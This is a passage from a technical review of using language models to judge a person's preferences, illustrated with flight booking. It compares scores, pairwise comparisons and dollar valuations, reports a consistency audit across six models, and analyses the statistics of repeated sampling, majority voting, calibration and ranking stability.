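A smaller study found a similar mismatch but is harder to interpret. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each and score every answer 50 times. The average scores within a pair differed by only 0.19 points out of ten for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, yet in many pairs the same answer won nearly every comparison. Yagubyan concludes that a forced choice can exaggerate a weak or nonexistent preference. But the answers had average scores of 9.3 and 9.4, so the scores may have been too close to the top of the scale to show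 real differences. Without an independent standard, the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

The results from Landesberg and from Tripathi and colleagues can be reconciled, because comparing two options side by side gives small differences more weight, relevant or not. This helps when two flights differ by $15 in fare or an hour in travel time, but does harm when they differ in how enthusiastically the airline describes them.

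That makes the Tripathi results less worrying for most of LILO's problems, where the model compares tables of measurements, which have no tone. They are more relevant to LILO's experiment with news summaries, where the model compares prose and could favour a confident style that the reader doesn't care about. The traveller's software could avoid much of the problem by removing the marketing text and giving the model only the fares, times and connections.

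### Choosing between the formats

Comparisons are the better choice when the software needs to find the best of a few similar options that differ in ways the person cares about. The software should present each pair in both orders and offer a tie as an answer if it can use one. Evidence so far favours comparisons for a search like LILO's, at least with the models tested.

Scores are better than comparisons when style or presentation could sway the result, or when many options are about equally good and the software shouldn't pick a winner. They also take far fewer model calls for long lists. The traveller's 400 flights need 400 scores but make 79,800 pairs. A sensible compromise is to score all 400, keep the top 20 and compare those in both orders, which takes 780 calls. The cut-off should be generous, because when scores are close together, her favourite flight could easily rank 25th.

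A probability of satisfaction is the right number when a decision depends on a threshold, such as whether to book a flight without asking her first. The standby ticket has an even chance of being flight B or C, so to evaluate it the software needs the sizes of the differences between utilities. Neither a probability of satisfaction nor a rating out of ten reliably provides these. Prices could, if they are consistent with the model's other answers.

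## Whether comparisons and prices fit one utility function

Ford and colleagues checked whether six models were self-consistent by comparing the dollar values each model gave for single items with its answers about pairs of items.

### Two questions about the same pair

The first kind of question describes an item, such as a flight without its fare, and the model outputs the most the person would pay for it. The second kind describes two offers, each an item with a listed price, and the model outputs how much the second price would have to change for the person to be indifferent between them. A positive number means the second price would have to rise, so the person prefers the second offer at the listed prices, and a negative number means they prefer the first.

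Quasi-linearity, the assumption that the utility of an offer is the item's value minus its price, connects comparisons and prices. Suppose U(x) is the value of flight x in dollars and buying nothing has a utility of zero. If the traveller would pay at most v for the flight, then buying it at that price is exactly as good as not buying it, so U(x) − v = 0 and the flight's value is v.

Now take flight x at price p and flight y at price q, and let r be the answer to the second question. Adding r to the price of y makes the two offers equally good:

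U(y) − (q + r) = U(x) − p

r = [U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p]

Every term on the right-hand side is either a listed price or an answer to the first kind of question, so together they determine the model's answer to the second kind.

Suppose the model estimates that the traveller would pay at most $420 for one flight and $480 for another, and the fares are $300 and $400. The first flight leaves her $120 better off and the second $80, so the first is better by $40 and r should be −$40. Prompting the model for r directly returns +$20, which favours the second flight. The two values of r differ by $60, or 17% of the average fare. Booking software would therefore choose a different flight depending on whether it subtracted fares from values or used the direct comparison.

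If the traveller's own preferences do fit the formula, at least one of the model's three answers that contributed to the $60 gap must be wrong by $20 or more, but we can't tell which from the gap alone.

### Adding up steps along a path

A second check uses only the comparison question. Write V(a) for the value of offer a after subtracting its price, so that the answer for a pair of offers should be V(b) − V(a). If the software goes from a to b through a third offer m, the two answers should add up to

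[V(m) − V(a)] + [V(b) − V(m)] = V(b) − V(a)

because V(m) cancels. The same happens with any number of steps.

If a model values offer m at $30 more than offer a, and offer b at $30 more than m, it must value b at $60 more than a to be consistent. If it answers $25 instead, its answers still rank the three offers in the same order, without a cycle, but no set of dollar values could produce all three answers. A model can therefore pass every test for cycles even when its prices don't fit one utility function.

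### The audit

Ford and colleagues wrote descriptions of 19 flights, 21 apartments and three hotel rooms. The rooms differed only in their rating (0.5, 2.8 or 5 stars), and each appeared at $100, $550 and $1,000 a night. Each domain had three preference descriptions. One traveller wanted a short trip and was "willing to pay somewhat more for a shorter flight, but price still matters".

The audit covered 48 combinations of a preference description and a pair of offers. For each combination, the model answered one direct question and four more that covered two different two-step paths between the offers. These 240 comparison questions and 60 questions about single items made 300 in total. Each model answered every question 15 times, in separate calls that didn't include any earlier answers.

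The overall test gives each item one free value and chooses the values so that the answers they imply are as close as possible to the model's average answers. The remaining error is the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of answers. The test doesn't require an hour of travel to be worth the same on every flight, so a badly chosen formula for the features can't explain a failure.

Even a self-consistent model would show some error by chance. To estimate how much, Ford and colleagues simulated 2,000 sets of answers that followed the fitted values but varied as much as the model's own answers, and refitted the values to each set. They tested each of the nine preference descriptions separately and used a stricter threshold than usual, because running nine tests makes a false alarm more likely. The percentages below are relative to the average listed price.

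| Model | Error, flights | Error, apartments | Error, hotels | Descriptions where the test rejected self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $17 (4.6%) | $38 (1.6%) | $109 (19.9%) | 9 of 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $8 (2.1%) | $48 (2.0%) | $104 (18.9%) | 9 of 9 |
| GPT-5.5 | $15 (4.0%) | $52 (2.2%) | $106 (19.2%) | 9 of 9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $11 (3.0%) | $74 (3.2%) | $128 (23.2%) | 9 of 9 |
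| Llama 3.3 70B | $18 (4.9%) | $142 (6.1%) | $198 (36.0%) | 9 of 9 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | $18 (5.0%) | $65 (2.8%) | $247 (44.9%) | 4 of 9 |

Qwen looks the most self-consistent in the last column, but its dollar errors are among the largest. Its answers were noisier, which makes inconsistency harder to detect. For one apartment description, Qwen's error was $67, and 38% of simulations of a self-consistent model with the same scatter produced an error at least that large. Claude's error on the same description was only $28, but simulations with Claude's scatter almost never produced one that large. A developer choosing between models should therefore look at the dollar errors as well as the number of rejections.

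Llama 3.3 70B did badly in all three domains. It is the model used in LILO's main experiments and one of the two used in LISTEN's. Neither system prompts for dollar amounts, so this result doesn't test either one directly.

The hotel errors are hard to compare with the flight and apartment errors. The fit had three free values to match 23 hotel questions per description, but 19 values for 38 flight questions and 21 values for 39 apartment questions. A fit with more free values can match conflicting answers more closely, so part of the difference between the domains comes from the design.

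The wording of the preference description also seems to matter. For flights, four of the six models had their largest error with the traveller who prioritized a short trip. For apartments, five of the six had their largest error with the renter who prioritized space. Both descriptions include the phrase "somewhat more" without a figure, so the model has to supply a dollar value for an hour or a square foot, and may supply a different one each time. But other descriptions use the same phrase, and three descriptions per domain are too few to isolate the cause.

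### Which answers conflict

The two local checks show where comparisons and prices fail to fit one utility function. In the next table, a conflict means the 95% confidence interval for the gap between two estimates excludes zero. A reversal is stricter, because the two estimates must favour opposite offers and each must be clearly different from zero.

| Model | Path check: conflicts | Path check: reversals | Items against pairs: conflicts | Items against pairs: reversals |
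|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 4.2% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 53.1% | 1.0% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% | 0% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39.6% | 0% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.2% | 2.1% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6.2% | 0% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

Every model's answers conflict more often between the two kinds of question than along paths of comparisons, and the gaps are generally larger. A system that asks only one kind of question would avoid this more serious problem but could no longer detect it.

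Reversals are much rarer than conflicts, and they don't occur where the gaps are largest. Adding up the results for all six models gives this:

| Items against pairs | Flights | Apartments | Hotels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap clearly at least 25% of the average price | 6 of 108 | 3 of 108 | 37 of 72 |
| Reversal | 12 of 108 | 6 of 108 | 1 of 72 |

The hotel offers are probably so far apart in price and quality that even a gap of $150 seldom changes which one wins. Flights have smaller gaps but more reversals. The range of 2.1% to 12.5% is therefore specific to these 48 comparisons, and reversals could be more common when a system chooses among the best few of 400 flights, where the differences are small.

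Some reversals may occur because the question is awkward. A positive number means the second offer could cost more, so a sign error would look like a change of preference, and either one would give the traveller the wrong flight. Ford and colleagues tried five variants and chose one with a clear sign convention, but they used only one wording for each kind of question in the audit.

They also tested longer paths by splitting two changes in flight time and two in apartment size into 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps each. With GPT-OSS 120B, the average gap between the direct answer and the sum of the steps grew from 8% of the price with two steps to 36% with 16. With Llama 3.3 70B, it grew from 0.5% to 10.5%. The gap was larger with 16 steps than with two for all six models.

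Rounding could produce this gap. If a slightly shorter flight is worth $6 and the model answers $10 every time, 16 steps add up to $160 instead of $96. The noise in each step also contributes. Four paths are too few to establish how fast the gap grows, but the test is a good reason not to estimate a large difference by adding up many small ones.

### Scores that contradict comparisons

A similar conflict appears when models grade text, a task that involves no prices. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had models score chatbot responses from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. In some cases, the response with the lower score won the comparison.

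Besides outright contradictions, Wang and colleagues' conflict rate counts pairs with equal scores where the comparison picked a winner, and pairs with different scores where the comparison was a tie. With only five possible scores, equal scores are common. They also recorded a tie whenever swapping the order changed the verdict, so order effects add to the rate. They don't report how many conflicts were outright contradictions.

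To repair the scores, they combine a finer scale, such as 1 to 100, with the probability-weighted scores described in the previous section. The table compares this approach with G-Eval, an earlier method that also uses score probabilities.

| Judge | Conflict rate, ordinary scores | G-Eval | TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 29.5% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
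| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 15.8% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 23.2% | 22.6% |

G-Eval already provided most of the improvement. The repair also doesn't always work. On maths questions, the average conflict rate for three smaller judges stayed at about 19.5%, and on writing tasks the rate for one of them, Qwen2.5 7B, rose from 21% to 30%.

For comparisons, the repair adds the probabilities of a win, a loss and a tie across both presentation orders and picks the outcome with the largest total, instead of declaring a tie whenever the orders disagree. This raised agreement with human-checked verdicts from 80.4% to 81.6% for Llama 3.1 70B, and from 72.1% to 78.9% for the 3B model.

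The repaired scores gained less. They were closer than the ordinary scores to the human-checked reference scores in only 45 to 57% of cases, depending on the judge and the scale. The conflict rate fell by 5 to 8 percentage points, so scores can become noticeably more consistent with comparisons but hardly any more accurate.

Weighting each possible answer by its probability probably wouldn't improve the dollar answers much, because Ford and colleagues had already averaged 15 calls per question, which has roughly the same effect. Coarse answers can explain many conflicts between five-point scores, but they probably don't explain errors of $100 or more on hotels.

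### When a sensible person would fail

The subtraction at the centre of the audit doesn't account for budgets. Suppose the traveller values the two flights at $420 and $480 but can't spend more than $440 on a ticket. If asked for the most she would pay, she would truthfully say $420 and $440. Subtracting fares of $300 and $400 leaves $120 and $40, which puts the second flight $80 behind. But if asked how much cheaper the second flight would have to be for her to like both equally, she would truthfully say $40, because a $360 fare is within her budget. The two figures differ by $40 even though her preferences are consistent.

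Ford and colleagues acknowledge this limit, along with cases where being richer changes what someone would pay, or where no amount of money would make up for a difference. One of their apartment descriptions mentions "a reasonable rental budget", so a model that took it literally might fail for a good reason. Five models had their largest apartment error with that description. But the time-focused flight description had a similar effect and doesn't mention a budget, so budgets are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

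The audit also leaves out simple choices. Its comparison question requires a dollar amount, whereas LILO's labels only record which outcome is better. To estimate dollar values from such choices, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, varied hotel room prices, had models choose between rooms, and fitted a choice model to the results. Ford and colleagues didn't test whether values estimated this way would match stated prices.

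Choices alone can fit one utility function well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a single utility function to each model's choices on each topic, using the models' own preferences about things like countries and policies. These functions correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, on average over seven models and four topics. The result is compatible with the audit, because predicting which option wins is much easier than matching the size of every difference.

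### People are inconsistent too

Economists have compared people's choices with their stated values since the 1970s. In the classic experiment, people choose between a safer bet, with a good chance of a moderate prize, and a riskier one, with a small chance of a large prize. Many choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, collected 323 such experiments and 424 newer ones. In 72% of the first set and 80% of the second, more people chose the safer option than their valuations implied.

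They show that this doesn't prove that people's preferences change with the question. If choices and valuations are noisy in different ways, and people differ from one another, the two percentages can differ even when everyone's preferences are stable. Under their strictest assumptions about noise, stable preferences only require both percentages to be on the same side of 50%. Just 20% of the older experiments and 12% of the newer ones clearly broke that rule.

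The newer experiments, in which the same people both chose and stated values, allowed a stronger test. O'Donoghue and colleagues assumed that preferences and noise follow bell curves, and sorted the experiments into 84 groups. They rejected stable preferences in 77% or 82% of the groups, depending on the method. Choices appeared more cautious than valuations in about half the groups and less cautious in the other half.

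These rates look similar to the 42 to 88% of conflicts between items and pairs in the language models, but O'Donoghue and colleagues analysed groups of people judging gambles, while Ford and colleagues analysed one model at a time, judging flights and rooms for an imaginary customer. Ford and colleagues propose giving people and models the same questions, which would show whether models are less consistent than people and whether both fail on the same comparisons. Even with similar failure rates, a model could be a poor stand-in for a traveller if her answers were inconsistent about landing times and the model's were inconsistent about airlines.

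### Passing with the wrong values

A model could pass the whole audit and still choose badly for the traveller, like the stand-in that always picks the cheapest flight. Suppose the model's values for her two flights are $600 and $760, while she values them at $420 and $480. With fares of $300 and $400, the model's values put the second flight $60 ahead. If it also answers +$60 to the direct question, it passes. But by her own values the first flight is better by $40, so the model will consistently book the wrong one.

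People can produce the same pattern. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. The irrelevant number changed the amounts, but the order was still sensible, with more than 95% of the students valuing the keyboard above a cordless trackball. The effect may be weaker than this experiment suggests. In *Anchoring in economics*, Maniadis combined 53 studies and found a moderate effect, smaller than early studies reported.

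Ariely and colleagues think that people choose a first figure somewhat arbitrarily and then keep later answers consistent with it. A language model could do the same if the software asked every question in one conversation, because the earlier answers would still be in the prompt. Ford and colleagues avoided this by using a separate call for each question. A developer who repeats their audit should do the same, or the model might pass only because its later answers follow its first guess.

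Training could have a similar effect. *FairJudge* describes a judge model trained partly to keep its scores consistent with its comparisons. A stand-in trained this way might do better on an audit like this one, but its answers would get closer to the traveller's only if the training also taught it something about what she wants.

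## What repeated sampling reveals

Ford and colleagues asked every question 15 times to tell lasting conflicts from random scatter. The traveller's software can also repeat a single question about her, which shows how much the model's answers vary and where their average settles.

### Vote shares and averages

Suppose the software prompts the model 15 times to choose which of flights A and B the traveller would prefer, listing B first in about half the calls, and 12 of the answers are B. The vote share for B is 12/15, or 0.80. With enough calls the share would settle at a long-run value, but 15 answers leave that value quite uncertain.

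The simplest 95% interval is the share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here it runs from 0.60 to slightly above 1, which is impossible, and after 15 votes out of 15 it would have no width at all. The Wilson interval avoids both problems:

( p + z²/2n ± z·√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n is the number of calls and z is 1.96. For 12 votes out of 15 it runs from about 0.55 to 0.93. For 15 out of 15 it runs from 0.80 to 1, and for 48 out of 60 from 0.68 to 0.88. So 15 calls can show that the model leans towards B, but they can't distinguish a slight lean from near certainty.

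For a numerical judgement, the software calculates the average of the n answers and their variance, which is the sum of the squared distances from the average divided by n − 1. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, and dividing that by √n gives the standard error of the average. Suppose 15 answers to "What is the most she would pay for flight B?" average $370, with a standard deviation of $40. The standard error is about $10, and the 95% interval runs from $348 to $392, using a multiplier of 2.14 for 15 answers instead of the 1.96 used for large samples.

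The most she would actually pay is $400. The interval was calculated correctly but doesn't contain this figure, because it is an interval for the model's long-run average, which can differ from her limit by any amount.

### What averaging can't remove

Write each answer as

yᵢ = v + b + eᵢ

where v is the amount she would pay, b is the persistent error and eᵢ is the sampling variation in call i, which averages zero over many calls and has variance σ². The average of n answers misses v by b + ē, where ē is the average of the n variations. The square of this miss is

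b² + 2bē + ē²

Over many repetitions the middle term averages zero, because ē does. If the calls are independent, ē² averages σ²/n. Therefore

mean squared error = b² + σ²/n

With a persistent error of $30 and a spread of $40, the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) falls like this:

| Calls | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 1 | $50 |
| 4 | $36 |
| 15 | $32 |
| 100 | $30 |

The first few calls bring most of the improvement. Going from 15 calls to 100 reduces the error by less than $2, and no number of calls brings it below $30.

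The software can estimate σ from the repeats, but they contain no information about b. Answers that cluster around $370 look the same whether she would pay $370, $400 or $600.

A persistent error can change which flight the software books only if the error differs between flights. If the model's limit is $30 too low for every flight, the gaps between flights are still right and the software books the right one. But if the limit is $30 too low for non-stop flights and $20 too high for flights with a connection, flight B's utility drops from 90 to 60 and flight A's rises from 70 to 90. The software then books A, however many times it asks the model.

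### When a majority vote helps

With pairwise judgements, the usual way to combine repeated answers is a majority vote. If each call is independent and right with probability p, the chance that most of n calls are right (for odd n) is

the sum, over every j above n/2, of C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n calls are right.

| One answer | 3 votes | 5 votes | 15 votes |
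|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 95% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 21% |
| 20% | 10% | 6% | 0.4% |

Taking a majority vote over repeated samples raises accuracy on pairs the model usually gets right and lowers it on pairs it usually gets wrong. Voting can therefore make a fairly good model less accurate overall. Suppose a model is always right on 60% of pairs and right 45% of the time on the rest. Its single answers are right 78% of the time. With 15 votes per pair, accuracy falls to 74%, and with more votes it approaches 60%.

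The accuracy of single answers doesn't determine how much voting will add, a point that *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) develops mathematically. Suppose two models are both right 75% of the time. The first has a 75% chance of being right on every pair, so voting takes its accuracy towards 100%. The second is always right on three quarters of the pairs and always wrong on the rest, so voting changes nothing. Calling each model twice on every pair distinguishes them, because the second model always gives the same answer twice, while the first does so only 62.5% of the time. The paper uses such two-call data to set upper and lower limits on the gain from voting.

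Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, found that taking more votes can raise or lower a model's score. Six models judged whether an AI coding agent's work met written requirements, and their verdicts were compared with human labels. Five of the models scored between 0.6 and 4 points higher with nine votes than with one, and most of the gain usually came within three to five votes. The score of the sixth, GPT-OSS 120B, fell by 3.6 points. On about 80% of the requirements, most of its nine verdicts were correct. On the other 20%, its accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 4.4% with five and zero with nine. The zero was inevitable because Peng and colleagues had sorted the requirements using the same nine runs, but this sorting did not guarantee the fall in the overall score.

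When there are more than two options, the most common answer can win without a majority. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) shows that the vote converges on whatever answer the model is most likely to give, right or wrong. If LISTEN's software sent the same batch of 32 flights to the model repeatedly, the model could pick the traveller's best flight in 30% of the calls, and that flight would still lose to one it picked in 35%.

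Voting across repeated samples can raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on most problems. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on 198 hard science problems. Voting raised average accuracy from 34% to 37% for a Qwen model and from 27% to 31% for a Llama model, but it lowered accuracy on 57% of the problems for Qwen and 66% for Llama. The averages rose because a few problems gained as much as 70 percentage points.

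### The mean and the most likely score

At temperature 0, a model that answers immediately gives its single most likely score. Averaging many samples at temperature 1 approximates the probability-weighted mean instead, and the two can favour different flights:

| | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Most likely | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight X | – | – | 40% | 25% | 35% | 7 | 7.95 |
| Flight Y | 30% | 20% | – | 50% | – | 8 | 6.70 |

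In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the two methods on pairs of chatbot answers for which people had marked the better one. They read the probability of each score directly from four models instead of making repeated calls. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 combinations of model, question format and dataset. The table shows the percentage of correct choices when the models scored each answer on its own, from 1 to 9, either immediately or after writing a brief explanation.

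| Model | Explanation first: most likely | Explanation first: mean | Score only: most likely | Score only: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 87.4 | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 79.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4 | 63.8 | 62.7 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3 | 64.6 | 66.0 | 75.2 |

Most of the mean's advantage comes from breaking ties. When the models gave scores without an explanation, the most likely scores for the two answers were equal in 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama, and each tie counted as half correct. On those same pairs, the mean picked the better answer 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. This accounts for about 3.7 of the 4 percentage points GPT-4o gained and 6.7 of the 7.1 Llama gained.

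### What written reasoning does to the spread

When the models wrote an explanation first, their scores were much less spread out. On the nine-point scale, the average standard deviation for GPT-4o fell from about 0.8 points to 0.3. Wang and colleagues think the model settles on one line of argument and loses its initial uncertainty. This would explain why the explanation reduced the accuracy of the mean more than that of the most likely score. Without the explanation, the mean was 6.5 percentage points more accurate on average across the four models in the table, and the most likely score only 1.4.

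But they measured the spread after a single explanation, which each model wrote by always taking the most likely next token. A different explanation might have led to a different score. Suppose the model settles on 8 whenever its explanation starts with the short journey and on 6 whenever it starts with the fare. After either explanation, the model will put almost all the probability on one score, even though that score depends on which explanation it wrote. Software has to repeat the whole call, including the explanation, to detect this.

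Explanations helped more when the models chose directly between two answers. Llama 3.1 8B, using the mean, was right 74.2% of the time with an explanation and 68.6% without, but GPT-4o did slightly better without one on the same dataset. Direct choice is the more relevant format for LILO because its prompt requires a line of reasoning before each 0 or 1. However, these 2024 models wrote only brief explanations, and models that reason at length may behave differently.

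### Eight samples and what they cost

Lail and Markham (2026) tested averaging with newer models in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*. Each of 1,753 examples had four chatbot answers, one of which was the best. The model scored every answer from 1 to 10, and the software picked the answer with the highest average. They turned off the models' extended reasoning and set the temperature to 1. The costs are relative to scoring each answer once with GPT-5.4.

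| Model | Right with 1 sample | Right with 8 samples | Cost of 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 79.2% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 71.4% | 0.4 |

Eight samples cost only five times as much as one, because the software requested them together and the provider charged for the prompt once. About 70% of the gain came from the first three samples. A small model sampled eight times can beat a large one sampled once at a similar price. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, scoring 84.8% at a cost of 1.3.

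Lail and Markham counted every tie as wrong, and the share of ties fell from 20.4% with one GPT-5.4 sample to 4.5% with eight. If every single-sample tie had been between the best answer and one rival, tossing a coin would have raised accuracy to about 82% without more samples. The actual figure would have been lower, because some ties surely left out the best answer. Still, a good part of the 9.8-point gain may come from finer scores, and a developer who needs only a tie-break could get one by comparing the tied options directly.

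Adding one sentence about what to look for raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7% to 74.7% with one sample and from 81.5% to 83.6% with eight. The added sentence barely changed how much repeated scores varied, so it must have helped in a way that averaging doesn't.

Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for averaging because it hides the variation in a model's answers without making them more accurate. At temperature 0, GPT-5.4 got 72.5% right with one sample and 77.1% with eight, so its answers still varied enough for averaging to help. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found that the consensus of three runs matched human judgements better than a single run did on average, and that turning sampling off reduced accuracy.

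### Where the spread comes from

If 15 answers about flight B range from $300 to $440, the software needs to identify the causes of the spread. Some of it comes from the random draw of tokens. Some may come from the traveller's unclear description, since the model can assign a different dollar value to her time in each call. The mixtures of rankings that Chawla and colleagues fitted could arise this way. Some may also reflect the traveller's own indecision.

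The software can measure the effect of an unclear description by adding the missing detail, such as "An hour of my time is worth about $30", and repeating the 15 calls. If the standard deviation falls from $40 to $15, the variance has fallen from 1,600 to 225, so the missing detail accounted for about 86% of the variance. The dollar figure can be invented because the software is testing the model, not predicting her preferences.

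The effect of random decoding is harder to isolate because it depends on the description. When two readings of the description are almost equally plausible, their token scores are close, and the temperature determines how often the less likely one appears. At temperature 0, the model may use the same reading every time, so the answers agree even though the description is just as vague.

Agreement among repeated answers can therefore be a poor sign that the model knows enough. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to predict how Americans had voted in the 2020 presidential election. In one test, the prompt contained a single fact about the voter, such as gender. For every group, Claude gave the same answer in all 20 repetitions, even though the order of the candidates alternated. The actual difference between men and women was only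 about 5.5 percentage points, so a well-informed guesser who knew only the voter's gender would have been close to undecided.

Calling the model repeatedly cannot measure the traveller's own indecision. Suppose the model's answers give B a vote share of 0.80 over A. That would describe her well if she chose between them on 15 different days and picked B 12 times, but it would understate her preference if she picked B every time. The model's answers would be the same in both cases, so the software has to ask her more than once to tell them apart.

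These sources call for different responses. More calls to the model reduce random decoding error, asking the traveller can clarify the description, and if she is undecided, either flight may be fine. The spread is a weak guide to mistakes, which limits its use in deciding when to ask her. Lail and Markham compared pairs of examples, one that a model had judged wrongly and one that it had judged correctly. The wrongly judged example had the larger spread only about 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

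### Turning a vote share into a probability

A vote share depends partly on the sampling temperature, so a share of 0.80 doesn't directly give the probability that the traveller agrees. If the model answers immediately, halving the temperature raises the share to 0.94.

A model's repeated answers can agree with each other more often than they are correct. Qi and colleagues also gave the models fuller profiles of real survey respondents and had them predict each person's vote five times. Claude gave the same answer all five times for more than 99% of respondents, but for 2020 it matched only about 85% of their reported votes. Because nearly all its predictions were unanimous, a unanimous prediction for that election had about an 85% chance of being right. Llama 3.1 8B was about as accurate for 2020, even though its five answers all agreed for only 84 to 90% of respondents, depending on the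 election.

Results are similar for science questions with known answers. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports that answers with high agreement were right more often than average but still far from reliable.

To turn a vote share into a probability, the software needs some of the person's own choices. It shows her a set of pairs, records what she picks, and samples the model on the same pairs without including her picks in the prompt. Then it fits a curve such as

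P(she agrees) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α + βx))), where x = ln((k + ½) / (n − k + ½))

and k is the number of votes out of n for the flight in question. The halves keep x finite when the vote is unanimous. Suppose the best fit is α = 0 and β = 0.5. Then 12 votes out of 15 mean a 65% chance that she agrees, and 15 out of 15 mean 85%.

The fitted curve should be tested on pairs that weren't used to fit it. A common measure is log loss, the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the curve gave to the option she chose. Lower is better, and predicting 50% every time scores 0.69. *OSCAR* (2026), a paper on correcting AI rankings for order effects, uses this procedure to predict human votes between answers from scores based on model judgements. It divides 80 prompts into five groups, fits the curve on four and tests it on the fifth, repeating this until each group has been the test group once. The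 log loss was about 0.56, roughly what a forecaster would get by being 75% sure every time and right 75% of the time.

The result holds only for the model, prompt and temperature that produced the votes. It also depends on whose choices were used. One traveller is unlikely to judge hundreds of pairs, and a curve fitted to many travellers' choices gives the chance that a typical traveller agrees.

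A calibrated probability helps software weigh risks, but calibration seldom changes which flight comes first, because adjusting the scores along a rising curve keeps the options in the same order. Landesberg found that this sort of calibration brought a model's scores closer to the reference scores without making the model better at choosing among answers.

### Stable answers and orderly answers

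Repeats can also show whether a whole ranking is stable. Suppose the software asks about every pair among 30 flights, builds a ranking, and then does it all again. Each run may contain few or many cycles, and the two rankings may or may not agree. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, point out that these are separate matters:

| | Rankings agree between runs | Rankings differ between runs |
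|---|---|---|
| Few cycles within a run | A steady, orderly judge | A judge that invents a new ranking each time |
| Many cycles within a run | A judge that repeats the same cycles | A judge that answers almost at random |

The coefficient of consistency measures order within a run. It is 1 minus the number of cycles of three divided by the largest number possible. Five flights form ten groups of three, of which at most five can be cycles, so one cycle gives 0.8. Kendall's τ measures agreement between runs. It is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

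Pokharel and colleagues had three small models decide which of two households should get housing first, or which of two emergency patients was more urgent. Three of the four datasets covered households and one covered patients. Llama 3 8B had the best coefficient of consistency on all four, but its agreement between runs ranked last on two and second on the other two. Qwen2.5 7B had the best agreement between runs on all four and the worst coefficient of consistency on three. A developer who checked only one of these measures would have picked a different model depending on which one it was.

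The agreement scores could be below 1 even if the model never changed an answer, because each run used a different random sample of 40% of the pairs. In a simulation with 30 items, agreement rose from about 0.55 when each run covered 20% of the pairs to 1 when it covered all of them, while the coefficient of consistency stayed at about 0.86. If a stand-in's answers are consistent within each run but its rankings differ between runs, the software may only need to cover more pairs.

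Runs can also be internally consistent but disagree with each other if the model writes a new feedback summary at the start of each run. All the comparisons in a run can follow its summary, and that summary can differ between runs.

### Samples that share one summary

The formula for the mean squared error assumed that errors in different calls were independent, but calls that share a feedback summary also share its error. If a summary puts the traveller's time at $20 an hour instead of $30, it takes $40 off the value of flight B's four-hour advantage over flight A in every call that uses it. Sixteen such calls contain sixteen independent draws of the decoding error but only one of the summary's error.

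To include this in the formula, add a term cⱼ for the error that summary j contributes to every answer based on it:

yⱼᵢ = v + b + cⱼ + eⱼᵢ

If cⱼ varies between summaries with variance ω², and the software divides n calls equally among m summaries, the variance of the overall average is

ω²/m + σ²/n

With a spread of $30 between summaries and $20 between calls that share one, 16 calls give these typical errors:

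| Summaries | Calls with each | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | $30 |
| 4 | 4 | $16 |
| 16 | 1 | $9 |

The persistent error b comes on top of these. It includes any mistake that all the summaries share.

Sampling from a single summary also makes the result look far more precise than it is. From a spread of $20, the software calculates a standard error of $5, but the typical error is six times as large. The software can detect the problem only by generating more summaries. Suppose it generates four, makes four calls with each, and the four averages have a variance of 1,000. The calls within each summary have a variance of 400, which alone would give averages of four calls a variance of 400/4 = 100. The remaining 900 is an estimate of ω², so the spread between summaries is about $30. This estimate is rough because it comes from only four summaries, but it shows that one summary is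 not enough.

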